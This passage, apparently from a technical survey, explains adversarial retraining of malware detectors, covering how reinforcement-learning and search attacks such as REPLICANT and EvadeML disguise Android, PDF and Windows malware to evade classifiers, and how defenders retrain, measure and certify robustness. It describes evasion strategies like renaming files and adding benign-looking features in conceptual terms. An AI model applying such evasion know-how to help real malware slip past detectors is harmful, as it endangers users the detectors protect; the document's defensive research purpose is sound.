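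For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues use a white-box version. A defender has no reason to save queries, so this version drops the decision to submit and checks the app after every modification. With s_t now standing for the malware score after t modifications, the reward is

$$r_t=5\,(s_t-s_{t+1}).$$

Ignoring the discount, the rewards in an episode of n modifications add up to 5(s_0 − s_n), which depends only on the first and last scores. In the earlier example with three gadgets, adding A earns 1.5 points, while adding B and then C earns 2.5. The agent can therefore learn to skip A, even though A has the largest immediate effect. It can also learn to accept a temporary rise in the score if that makes a later gadget more effective.

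### How much of the success comes from the search

McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with earlier Android attacks in a black-box test. The surrogate and the target each used one of seven detectors, one of three feature lists and one of two training periods, which gives 7² × 3² × 2² = 1,764 pairings. The attacker prepared on the surrogate and then had 20 queries per sample to evade the target. The table shows average results for all pairings and for matched pairings, where both models had the same design, features and training period.

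| Attack | Success, matched pairings | Success, all pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random selection | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

AdvDroidZero chooses changes from a tree and updates the tree according to how each change affects the detector's confidence. EvadeDroid tries gadgets at random and keeps those that lower the confidence. Both normally get this confidence from the target, but here they had to use the surrogate's, so their results reflect stricter conditions than they were designed for.

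All the attacks except AdvDroidZero used the same capability set. AdvDroidZero used a reduced set of 662 changes because it performed worse with the full one. In a smaller experiment with matched models, AdvDroidZero's success rate was 51.8% with the reduced set and 34.7% with the full set, while REPLICANT's was 76.6% and 95.5% respectively. REPLICANT's success rate was 19 percentage points lower with the reduced set, but still higher than AdvDroidZero's, so the reduced set does not explain REPLICANT's lead.

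The random baseline, which chooses at random when to submit and which applicable gadget to add, evaded the target 59.4% of the time, about three-quarters of REPLICANT's rate. It did slightly better than EvadeDroid and nearly as well as AdvDroidZero. A paper that introduced this capability set together with a new search method could therefore report a success rate near 60% even if the method were no better than random choice.

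The random attacker's 59.4% success rate reflects masking and its 20 attempts as well as the transformations. It also depends on the age of the detector. Random selection succeeded 46.2% of the time on malware from the target's training year and 87.6% on malware from three years later. Results also varied widely between detectors. Against DRMD in the matched test, random selection succeeded 16.8% of the time and REPLICANT 90.2%, so REPLICANT's strategy accounted for most of its success there.

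Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a good search either. McFadden and colleagues adapted five earlier agents from attacks on Windows malware detectors and gave them the same gadgets. The best agent reached 73.2% across all pairings, and the other four ranged from 56.6% to 71.2%. Three of those four did about as well as random selection or worse.

A learned policy also transfers to a new target better than finished adversarial examples do. When McFadden and colleagues used REPLICANT to modify apps to evade the surrogate and then submitted them to the target, 43.3% evaded it. Applying the policy directly to the target gave the 78.8% in the table. The comparison favours the policy because it can keep modifying an app for up to 20 queries, but on average it overtook the finished examples within three queries.

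### Variety and speed

An attacker needs only one disguise that works, while a defender wants training examples that cover as many ways past the detector as possible. APG is deterministic, so it always disguises a given app the same way against the same detector, and it tends to reuse a small group of effective gadgets. For training, REPLICANT instead collects every evasion the agent finds while it is still learning. At that stage the agent draws gadgets at random according to their probabilities, so it produces many different disguises for the same app. McFadden and colleagues credit this variety for the broader robustness of the detectors they hardened with REPLICANT.

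The number of examples can overstate their variety. EvadeML found 16,985 variants that evaded PDFrate, an average of 34 for each original file, but they came from only 72 sequences of mutations. Many of the variants therefore came from applying the same sequence to different files.

The search needs to be fast because the defender has to repeat it whenever the model changes. EvadeML's sandbox checks make it slow, and Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files to generate training examples, partly to reduce the running time. A defender can also stop each search early. Lucas and colleagues limited some attacks to a few iterations and trained on the modified files whether or not they evaded the detector. A file that raises the loss without crossing the threshold can still be useful for training. Training on Disp examples generated with one iteration reduced the success rate of full-length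 Disp attacks from 90% to 30%. With ten iterations, the rate fell to 9%, but each example took more than three times as long to generate.

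## Retraining in rounds until the attack fails

Each evasion that the search finds becomes a training example. One round is rarely enough, because a model that has learned to recognise one disguise may still miss others. The defender therefore attacks and retrains repeatedly. Tong and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Attack the classifier, starting from each malicious training example.
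3. Label the results "malicious", add them to the training data without duplicates, and train the classifier again.
4. Return to step 2. Stop when the attack produces nothing new, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Nobody has to inspect the new examples to label them, since a disguised program keeps the label of the program it came from.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features. Feature a records whether a program performs a certain malicious action, b whether it has a suspicious filename, and c whether it contains a string that is common in benign software. The attacker needs the action, so a is fixed, but they can replace the filename and add the string.

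The training data contain one piece of malware, 110, and one benign program, 001, where the digits give a, b and c in that order. From 110 the attacker can reach 111, 100 and 101. The table shows one way the retraining could go.

| Round | Malicious training examples | The detector flags a program if | Evasion found | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | b and not c | 111 | 100% |
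| 2 | 110, 111 | b | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 110, 111, 100 | b or not c | 101 | 100% |
| 4 | 110, 111, 100, 101 | a | none | 0% |

Every rule in the table classifies its own training data correctly. The first rule flags programs that have a suspicious filename and lack the benign string, so the attacker adds the string. After retraining, the second rule depends only on the filename, so the attacker changes the name. The third rule looks odd but fits all four examples available by then. The attacker evades it by changing the name and adding the string.

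That last evasion, 101, has the same filename and string features as the benign program, 001. Any rule that classifies both correctly has to use a, which the attacker can't change. The rules "a" and "b and not c" both fitted the two original training examples, so the data favoured neither.

The attack success rate stays at 100% for three rounds because the attacker needs only one reachable disguise that evades the detector. The detector is still improving, since the number of such disguises falls from three to two to one. Progress also depends on which evasion the search finds. If the attacker had used 101 in the first round, the second rule would already have had to use a.

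Examples from earlier rounds have to stay in the training data, because a defender who trains only on the latest evasions can keep letting earlier ones through again. Suppose the defender had dropped 111 before training the third rule, leaving 110 and 100 as malware and 001 as benign. The rule "not c" fits those three examples, but it lets 111 through again.

Now suppose the training data also include a legitimate remote-support tool that performs the same action as the malware, has an ordinary filename and contains the benign string. Its vector is 101, the same as that of the fully disguised malware, so the detector must classify both programs the same way. If it flags 101, it raises a false alarm on the tool, and if it passes 101, it misses the malware. Retraining cannot give perfect accuracy here because the three features are identical for the two programs, so the defender would have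 to add a feature that distinguishes them.

This case also shows that the procedure can stop while the attack still works. If the detector passes 101, the attacker will submit 101 in every round. That example is already in the training data, so the attack produces nothing new and retraining ends with an attack success rate of 100%. A round with no new examples means the attack has failed only if the classifier classifies all its training examples correctly.

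### The guarantee

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) analysed this kind of retraining, which they call RAD, in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They show that it minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk, which is the lowest loss any model could achieve on data the attacker has modified. The result applies to any learning algorithm and any model of the attack.

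Minimising adversarial risk directly is hard because any change to the parameters θ may change which disguise is worst. The defender would therefore have to solve the attacker's problem again for each candidate θ. Retraining avoids this by fixing the examples during each round, so the learning algorithm has an ordinary list of labelled inputs to fit.

To see why this gives a bound, write A(θ, z) for the program that the attack produces from the malware z against the model θ. If the attack fails, A(θ, z) is z itself. Let B(θ) be the total loss on benign programs. The adversarial risk on the training data is

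$$R(\theta)=B(\theta)+\sum_i L\big(\theta,\varphi(A(\theta,z_i)),\text{malicious}\big).$$

Let N_i be the set of all versions of the malware z_i in the training data, including the original. Retraining minimises

$$S(\theta)=B(\theta)+\sum_i\sum_{z\in N_i}L\big(\theta,\varphi(z),\text{malicious}\big).$$

Suppose the procedure stops with parameters θ* because the attack has produced nothing new. Then every A(θ*, z_i) is already in N_i. Its loss is therefore one of the terms in the inner sum. Losses are never negative, so one term cannot exceed the whole sum, and

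$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\;\le\;R(\theta^*)\;\le\;S(\theta^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no model can have a lower risk than the minimum. The right inequality depends on the stopping condition. If the attack could still produce a program outside N_i, S would not include that program's loss, which could be as high as the attacker could make it.

The bound may be loose. If a piece of malware has four versions in the training data with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the attack's result has a loss of at most 0.3, but the four versions add 0.7 to S. The bound is most useful when S is close to zero. In the example with three features, the final rule makes no errors on the training data, so if each error counts as a loss of one, S and the adversarial risk are both zero. With the remote-support tool included, S is at least one for every rule, so retraining cannot lower it below one.

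The bound covers only the malware in the training data, so the defender still has to test the model on malware it hasn't seen. The bound also holds only if the procedure runs until the attack adds nothing, so it doesn't apply if the defender stops after a set number of rounds. If the learning algorithm finds only an approximate minimum of S, as is usual for neural networks, R(θ*) is still at most S(θ*), but the bound may be higher than it needs to be.

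The guarantee also applies only to the attack A, because R measures the loss under A. A stronger search could find a disguise that A misses. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen extend their analysis to attacks that only approximately solve the attacker's problem. A randomised search such as EvadeML is a further difficulty because it may find nothing new in one run and succeed in the next.

If the number of possible feature vectors is finite, the procedure must eventually stop, because each round adds at least one new vector. For a detector with thousands of features, this could take far longer than any defender can wait. In practice, the attack usually fails because its search has become too weak for the hardened model.

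McFadden and colleagues retrained Android detectors with REPLICANT for 15 rounds, training a new attack policy in each round. When every round had the same amount of policy training, the number of new evasions collapsed after five rounds. When they doubled the amount every five rounds, the attack produced new evasions in all 15. A defender who took the collapse as a sign of success would have stopped with many evasions still undiscovered.

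### PDF detectors retrained on 40 files

Tong and colleagues tested the procedure on PDF malware detectors, using EvadeML as the attack. SL2013 looks for 6,087 structural paths, each the shortest route from a document's root to one of its objects. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing and uses 961 features. PDFRate-R approximates the PDFrate detector with 135 numbers describing a file's contents and metadata, such as its size and how often particular keywords occur.

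The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign files. Tong and colleagues chose 40 malicious files at random from 400 whose behaviour the sandbox could reliably identify. In each round, they used EvadeML to try to disguise all 40 and added the resulting files to the training data. To test the final detectors, they ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the share of these files for which the attack failed.

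| Detector | Resisted before retraining | Resisted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% |

For SL2013, the procedure stopped after ten rounds because EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40 files. The early rounds were not enough, as in the example with three features, and EvadeML began to fail noticeably only after the sixth. Ten rounds of 40 files add at most 400 examples to a training set of about 10,000, so a small number of well-chosen examples made a large difference. The detectors stayed almost as accurate as before on files that nobody had attacked.

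Forty files were enough to protect 100 others, probably in part because EvadeML reuses successful mutations. When one inserted page can disguise many files, a detector that has learned to ignore that page in a few should also recognise the rest.

The results may overstate how well the retrained detectors would perform against a real attacker, because EvadeML inserted objects from the same external benign PDFs in both training and testing. The detectors may have learned to associate objects from those files with malware. An attacker with different benign PDFs would insert different objects, and this test doesn't measure how well the detectors would perform against them.

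Tong and colleagues also tried a version of PDFRate-R that records only whether each feature is zero. To their surprise, it resisted EvadeML on all 100 files without any retraining. Yes-or-no values remove many of the attacker's options, since adding more copies of a keyword that is already present, for example, no longer changes the feature vector. The choice of features can therefore protect a classifier without retraining, but the effect is hard to predict. SL2013 and Hidost also use yes-or-no features and were easy to evade.

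### Attacking the model between batches

Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, so the defender can attack the current model as it trains instead of waiting for the end of a round. Lucas and colleagues did this with MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes. They started from a version that had already finished ordinary training, and each further batch contained four original files and four adversarial ones. The objective gives the two kinds of example equal weight:

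$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\tfrac12\max_{x'\in P(x)}L(\theta,x',y)+\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big].$$

Here P(x) is the set of permitted versions of the file x. Training lasted up to 55,000 batches, enough for one pass through the data, and used about 220,000 adversarial examples. The guarantee for retraining doesn't cover this method, because the model trains on each adversarial example as it arrives, and the defender doesn't keep the examples and check at the end whether the attack can produce anything new.

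The adversarial examples came from benign programs as well as malware. If all the files with displaced instructions had been malware, the detector could have lowered its loss by treating displacement itself as a sign of malware. It would then have caught the training attack without learning anything about what the programs do, and it might have flagged benign software whose code looked similar.

Lucas and colleagues attacked 100 malicious files that the model had not seen, allowing up to 200 iterations, and repeated the attacks five times. An attack succeeded if it brought a file's score below the detector's threshold, which they set separately for each detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign files. The table gives the best result for each attack when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack.

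| Attack | Success before | Success after | Training examples in the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, which moves instructions | 90% | 5% | Up to ten iterations, with all three size limits |
| IPR, which rewrites instructions in place | 26% | 6% | Up to ten iterations |
| Kreuk, which adds unused bytes | 84% | 30% | Added bytes limited to 1% of the file |

The IPR attack started out much weaker than the others, so its low final success rate reflects less improvement than the similar figure for Disp. The success rate of Disp attacks fell quickly at first, reaching 21% after 10,000 batches and 14% after 55,000, averaged over detectors trained with different numbers of attack iterations. The attacks used in training also became less effective as the model improved. Early ones often succeeded within a few iterations, while later ones nearly always used all the iterations allowed.

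Training on stronger attacks can make a detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on files enlarged by up to 5% as well as by 1%, the success rate of Kreuk attacks rose from 84% to 94%. The larger additions made the detector worse at distinguishing ordinary malware from benign files. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so lenient that the detector caught only 17% of unmodified malware, down from 96%, so disguised malware could pass with little effort. Training only on files enlarged by 1% avoided this loss of accuracy and gave some protection against larger additions.

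### Fifteen rounds against an antivirus classifier

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested AutoRobust on the classifier that reads reports of a program's behaviour. They collected reports from 26,200 Windows programs, 8,600 benign and 17,600 malicious. All the malware came from three families, virlock, vobfus and shipup, which they chose because these programs show malicious behaviour without an internet connection. They trained a binary version of the classifier to separate malware from benign software and a multiclass version to identify the malware's family. An attack on the multiclass version succeeds if it hides the malware's family.

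Each of the 15 rounds begins with a new reinforcement-learning agent that has no experience from earlier rounds. The agent trains against the current classifier by modifying one report after another. All the resulting reports, including those that never evaded the classifier, join a pool of adversarial examples and keep their original labels. The classifier then trains for one pass on a mixture of original and adversarial reports.

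Tsingenopoulos and colleagues start each round with a new agent because old ones often failed against the retrained classifier. Such a failure is weak evidence that the classifier has no weaknesses left, because an agent that has learned to exploit filenames may have no other strategy, while a new agent can discover one. During the 15 rounds, the classifier recognised nearly all unseen examples made by the agent it had just trained on, but new agents continued to find evasions for several rounds.

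At the end, they trained another new agent for longer and tested it on reports that neither the agent nor the classifier had seen. They included only reports that the classifier had identified correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Changes allowed | Success before AutoRobust | Success after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1,000 | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Binary | 2,000 | 80.2% | 1.6% |
| Multiclass | 1,000 | 100% | 0.0% |
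| Multiclass | 2,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that the final success rate was always zero, but their results with 2,000 changes contradict this. The difference is small, though it matters for a claim of full robustness. An attacker allowed 2,000 changes can do anything that one allowed 1,000 can, so the higher limit is the harder test. Gradient-based adversarial training, which they used for comparison, left the success rate against the binary classifier above 70% with either limit.

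The result is impressive for a component of a commercial product, but the malware was unusually uniform. It came from only three families, so the classifier may be able to recognise a few behaviours that each family always shows and that AutoRobust's rules don't let the agent remove. Malware from hundreds of families would have less in common, and some of it might show no such behaviour. The collapse that McFadden and colleagues later found also calls for caution, because a search that finds nothing against a hardened classifier may have been too short. The longer final attack partly addresses this concern.

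In some runs, the multiclass classifier's accuracy on ordinary reports dropped during retraining. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from earlier data as it adapts to new data. Changing the ratio of original to adversarial reports greatly reduced the problem, and in later rounds the classifier was able to learn both.

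### What the model learns to ignore

Retraining changes which features help the model reduce its loss. Suppose that in the original data most malware from a certain family writes a file called vbxjf.exe and no benign program does, so the name is an excellent predictor. After a few rounds, the training data also contain reports of the same malware with many other filenames, all labelled "malicious". A model that depends on the original name gets these reports wrong, so training reduces the weight on the name and increases the weight on features the versions still share.

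Additions have a similar effect, but only on signs of harmlessness. An attacker can add a system call that is typical of benign software, so finding that call in a report no longer shows that the program is benign. A suspicious call is still informative, because the attacker can't remove a call that the malware needs. A model that resists additions should therefore put little weight on signs of harmlessness and more on signs of harm. In the example with three features, c is a sign of harmlessness that the attacker can add, and the final rule doesn't use it.

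Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used the explainer to check whether the classifier had changed in this way. In each round, they counted how many of the entries the explainer selected came from each category. For the binary classifier, files made up a disproportionate share at first, but that share later fell. The shares of registry keys and API calls grew, and both remained important, while the share of executed commands rose steadily. In the retrained multiclass classifier, API calls became the largest category.

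The rise of API calls fits the explanation well, because they are the only category in which AutoRobust doesn't allow replacements. The rise of executed commands is harder to explain, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call it surprising. It probably happens because the agent can change little in a command beyond the names inside it, so the command still shows what the program is meant to do.

Registry keys fit this pattern less well. AutoRobust's rules let the agent replace them as freely as filenames, yet the classifier came to rely on them more. The agents may have rarely changed them. In the disguised report printed in the paper, the agent altered files, a command and a mutex, but not the registry keys. Retraining teaches a model to ignore the features that the attack changes during training, which may be fewer than those it is allowed to change.

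The counts are only indirect evidence of how the classifier works. They are shares of a total, so one category can rise because another has fallen. They measure how often an entry was selected, not how much it affected the score. A classifier that has learned to ignore filenames could also produce the same counts as one that has learned to recognise the agent's filenames. The agent builds many of its names from random English words, and a classifier could treat such names as a sign of malware. The final test would not reveal this, because the new agent formed names in the same ways.

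### Why the added examples need correct labels

Retraining works only because the disguised programs are labelled "malicious". Companies often label new files with the help of existing detectors, and a disguise that fools one detector may fool another. If it does, the disguised malware enters the training data labelled "benign".

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured the effect of such mistakes. They disguised Windows malware with several attack programs, then added some of the disguised files to the training data of a classifier built from decision trees. They varied the share of disguised files in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of those files with the wrong label from none to all. For each combination, they trained a new classifier and tested it on disguised malware kept out of training.

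In a dataset of malware from 17 families, 26.1% of the disguised test files evaded a classifier trained on the original data. When mislabelled disguised files made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. Adding correctly labelled disguised files generally brought the rate below 26.1%. It was still mostly below that level when one in ten of the added files was mislabelled, but above it when one in five or more were.

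Košťál and Jureček repeated the experiment with a more varied dataset, in which 72.9% of the disguised files evaded the original classifier. The added files still helped even when one in five of them was mislabelled, and in some cases when three in ten were. The proportion of mislabelled files a defender can tolerate therefore depends on the data.

In the example with three features, the attacker's evasion after the first round is 111. If the defender adds it to the training data wrongly labelled as benign, the original rule, "b and not c", already fits all the data, so retraining changes nothing. The attack then produces 111 again, and the procedure stops after a single round because it has found nothing new. With real data, a wrong label can do more harm. Disguised files from the same attack program often share features, and a classifier trained on files with those features labelled benign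 may miss other malware that has them.

Košťál and Jureček tested each classifier on stored files and did not attack it again after training. The lower evasion rates with correct labels therefore show only that the classifier had learned to recognise existing disguises, a weaker result than those of Tong and colleagues or Tsingenopoulos and colleagues. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check whether the disguised programs still worked, so some of the files they counted as correctly labelled malware may have been harmless. The damage from wrong labels was large enough that neither limitation casts much doubt on it.

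The damage barely showed on ordinary test data. Košťál and Jureček used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On that data, the classifier trained on the original data and the one that let 92.8% of the disguised malware through both scored 0.9960.

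## Measuring the attack success that remains

Testing a detector on adversarial examples saved from training can also mislead. A defender can hold back some of the disguised programs from each round and measure what share of them the retrained detector catches. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this share the robust accuracy and warn that it does not indicate the true level of robustness. The same attack policy produced both the held-back programs and the training examples. If that policy mostly renamed files, a detector that has learned to ignore filenames will catch nearly all of the held-back programs, even if it has other weaknesses.

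Results from McFadden and colleagues suggest how large the error can be. They tested hardened Android detectors against white-box policies that they had trained earlier and no longer updated. These policies evaded the original detectors 99.9% of the time and the hardened ones 0.1% of the time. A white-box attacker working directly against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The first test covered up to three years of malware and the second covered two, so the two rates for the hardened detectors are not strictly comparable, but the different periods are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

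### Testing with a new attacker

The remedy is to freeze the detector, train a new attacker against it from scratch, and measure the attacker's success on programs not used to train either one, as AutoRobust's final test did. Unseen programs matter because the detector may have memorised disguised versions of its training malware, and the attacker may have learned disguises that work only on the programs it was trained on.

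Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend training the new attacker until its policy converges, meaning that further training no longer improves it. This is a sensible stopping rule, but a policy can stop improving because it is stuck with a poor strategy.

### The p-robustness theorem

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues support their test with a theorem about a Markov decision process in which the attacker's actions are the transformations in its capability set C. According to the theorem, a model resists evasion by this attacker with probability p if and only if the optimal policy in that process has an expected reward of 1 − p.

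The proof gives the attacker a reward of 1 for evading the model within a maximum number of steps T, and 0 for failing. For any policy π, the expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=1\cdot P(\text{evasion})+0\cdot P(\text{no evasion})=P(\text{evasion}).$$

The expected reward of the optimal policy π* equals the probability that it evades the model, so the model resists the optimal attacker with probability p if and only if that expected reward is 1 − p.

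This nearly restates the definition. "Robust with probability p" means the best attacker fails with probability p, and the average of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure is always the success rate. The same argument applies to any game that a player either wins or loses.

The more substantial claim is that the decision process represents the attacker's problem correctly. If each transformation has one fixed result and the state records the whole program, the optimal policy succeeds on every program that has an evasion within T steps, and 1 − p is the share of programs with such an evasion. AutoRobust's agent only approximates this ideal, because it receives a summary of 32 numbers instead of the full report and some of its actions insert random text. Even the best policy for that agent could therefore miss an existing evasion.

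Nobody knows the optimal policy for a realistic detector. The proof relies on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy to increase its expected reward. Repeated adjustments can end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do better. For a trained policy π̂, all that is certain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]=1-p.$$

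The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A trained agent can miss an evasion, as the greedy search did in the example with three gadgets. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that if an agent cannot find a path to an evasion, the evasion is either unreachable or does not exist, but this is true of an exhaustive search and not of a trained agent.

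### What zero successes can show

The proof also treats the expected reward as an average over N attacks. In a real test, N is limited, and the average is only an estimate. Suppose an attacker's true success rate is q. The probability of seeing no successes in n independent attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

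If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is 2.95%. If none of 1,000 succeeds, the limit is 0.30%, and supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000 attacks without a success. Tong and colleagues found that a yes-or-no version of PDFRate-R resisted EvadeML on all 100 test files, which is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. Their retrained Hidost detector let two of 100 files through, so the upper limit is about 6%.

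These limits assume independent attacks. Lucas and colleagues attacked 100 files five times each, but that is not equivalent to attacking 500 files, because if one attack on a file fails, the next will probably fail too. Malware from one family raises the same problem. If 1,000 test programs are near-copies of 20 originals, the evidence may be closer to that from 20 attacks. When none of 20 attacks succeeds, the upper limit is about 14%.

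The calculation also applies to only one trained detector and one attacker. A larger test narrows the uncertainty about how often that attacker succeeds, but it doesn't measure how often a better attacker would. Chance affects training, so supporting a claim about the training method requires several separately trained detectors. McFadden and colleagues repeated their experiments with two training periods and with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

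### Conditions that determine the rate

A success rate means little without the capability set, the budget of changes, the attacker's access, the search effort and the selection of test inputs. McFadden and colleagues report all five for their black-box test of REPLICANT:

| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Capability set | The fixed list of gadgets from earlier work |
| Budget of changes | At most 100 steps per program, counting both modifications and submissions |
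| Access | The target's verdict only, plus a surrogate trained on different data |
| Search effort | 25,000 practice episodes for each policy, then 20 queries per test program |
| Test inputs | Malware from the year after the target's training period that every detector caught before the attack |

The choice of test inputs can greatly change the measured success rate. McFadden and colleagues labelled their apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. In the main experiment, they counted an app as malicious if at least two programs flagged it, and REPLICANT's average success rate was 78.8%. When they required four, the rate rose to 94.1% with the same attack method and gadgets. They attribute the rise to a larger test set and to surrogates that imitated the targets better.

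Testing only malware that the detectors already catch isolates the effect of the attack, but it leaves out malware that they miss without any changes. The detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 63.8% of unmodified malware from 2022. If a detector misses 40% of unmodified malware and an attack succeeds on 10% of the rest, the attack success rate is 10%, but 46% of the malware gets through.

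The false-alarm rate should also be reported with the attack success rate, because a detector that flags every program has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Lucas and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the false-alarm rate in their tests.

### Assumptions that distort comparisons

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) originally listed five evaluation pitfalls. The revised version instead lists four questionable assumptions, each with a recommendation, and these can serve as a checklist.

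The first assumption is that the share of attacks a hardened model resists is enough to judge its training. Some models are hard to attack before any hardening, so Bostani and colleagues propose measuring the improvement relative to the room available for it:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times100,$$

where R_v and R_h are the percentages of attacks resisted before and after adversarial training. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, Disp attacks fell from 90% success to 5%, and IPR attacks from 26% to 6%. The final rates are almost equal, but the relative improvement is 94% for Disp and 77% for IPR. This measure is useful for comparing training methods. Someone choosing a detector to deploy still needs the final rate, because that determines how many attacks get through.

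An attacker with full knowledge of the model represents the worst case only if it can make the same changes as other attackers and its search makes good use of the extra information. Real attacks rarely meet both conditions, so the recommendation to test with several kinds of attacker is sound. Bostani and colleagues found that EvadeDroid, which uses only a detector's outputs, often outperformed Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack against hardened neural networks. The two attacks use different transformations, so the result does not show that knowing less helps.

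The advice on repeated experiments is less convincing. Bostani and colleagues point out that repetition takes a lot of resources and does not remove all randomness, and they suggest fixing the random seeds in large studies. Their own study trained more than 1,000 models and took over six months, so their concern about resources is reasonable. But a fixed seed only lets others reproduce a result, and a different seed might have given a different one. In one of their experiments, a hardened decision tree resisted 58.1% of attacks when training allowed 50 changed features, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. The drop at 55 could be a real effect or an accident of one training run, and only more runs with different seeds could show which.

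The last assumption is that an attack is realistic if the malware still works, even if preprocessing would remove the disguise. If adversarial training reduces the success of such an attack, the defender gains protection that a simple filter would already provide. Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend testing with attacks that meet all of Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions.

### Proving that no evasion exists

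Certified robustness methods prove that no change in a defined set alters the classifier's output, rather than searching for changes that do. An attack gives a lower bound on the best attacker's success, while a certificate can give an upper bound if the set includes every change the attacker can make.

For a linear detector with yes-or-no features and an attacker who can only add features, a single sum can prove that no attack on a given app will succeed. Suppose the app has a score of 2.0 and the threshold is 0.5. The attacker lowers the score as far as possible by adding every missing feature with a negative weight. If those weights add up to −1.2, the score cannot fall below 0.8, so no combination of gadgets evades the detector. If they add up to −2, the score could fall to 0 and the proof fails, but an attack may still be impossible because there may be no real app with all those features.

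Neural networks and large collections of decision trees allow no such simple calculation. One alternative is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply it to Windows programs described by 2,381 features. They divide the features into groups of about 50. For each copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The detector classifies 50 copies, and a statistical formula converts the votes into p_lower, a cautious estimate of the majority's true share at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is

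$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}}),$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies receive the label "malicious" and σ is 0.3. This gives a p_lower of about 0.78 and a radius of about 0.23. According to Giri and colleagues, no feature vector within that L2 distance of the original can change the verdict. The smoothed detector was 99.81% accurate on unmodified files, slightly better than the ordinary version's 99.75%, although that test used milder noise than the example.

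With 50 copies and the same noise, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of only about 0.3. Adding one item changes a count by 1, so unless the features have been rescaled, a single addition falls outside the certified ball. The ball also contains feature vectors that no program can have.

A more basic problem with the proof is that the formula assumes Gaussian noise on every feature, but in this method each feature reaches the classifier unaltered in about 72% of the copies. A tiny change to one feature could therefore affect most of the votes, and the formula does not rule that out.

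Giri and colleagues also tested real programs modified by software that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of them and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting was barely a threat to either. The two detectors differed clearly only after the researchers added artificial noise to the feature vectors, which a real attacker may have no way to do.

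Other certificates cover changes to the file itself. DRSM, a 2023 detector that Giri and colleagues include in their comparison, divides a file into windows of bytes, classifies each separately and takes a vote. Suppose there are 20 windows and 13 vote "malicious". An attacker who overwrites one continuous run of bytes shorter than a window can affect at most two windows, so at least 11 "malicious" votes remain and the verdict stands. This guarantee holds for any bytes the attacker writes, including bytes that no search has tried. It doesn't cover Disp and IPR, because they can change bytes in many parts of a program.

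## Whether the training examples must be valid inputs

An example is valid for retraining if the attacker could modify the original malware to produce that feature vector, even if nobody builds the modified program. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see this as an advantage for the defender, who needs only the features, while the attacker has to deliver working malware. Generating valid examples still requires a capability set, a record of side effects and a search constrained by both, whereas a gradient-based attack on the feature vector requires only the model.

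Tong and colleagues note that most work on robust classifiers takes the easier route of changing the features directly, without requiring that a real input could produce them. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) still does this. It describes a detector that trains on shifted versions of the numbers representing each malicious text. The software adds a random offset, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and limits the change in each number to 25% of the average magnitude in its block of features. The shifted vector keeps the label "malicious", and the procedure doesn't check whether any text could produce it.

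Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defenders should train with "all those and only those" transformations that a real attacker can carry out. A defender who leaves out a real attack has not prepared the model for it, but the evidence is mixed on whether the training examples must all be valid.

### What impossible examples do to a model

In principle, a defender can do without validity. Let U(z) be the set of vectors that the training attack can produce from the malware z, possible or not. If U(z) includes the vectors of all the real disguises, then

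$$\max_{z'\in R_C(z)} L(\theta,\varphi(z'),\text{malicious})\;\le\;\max_{x'\in U(z)} L(\theta,x',\text{malicious}).$$

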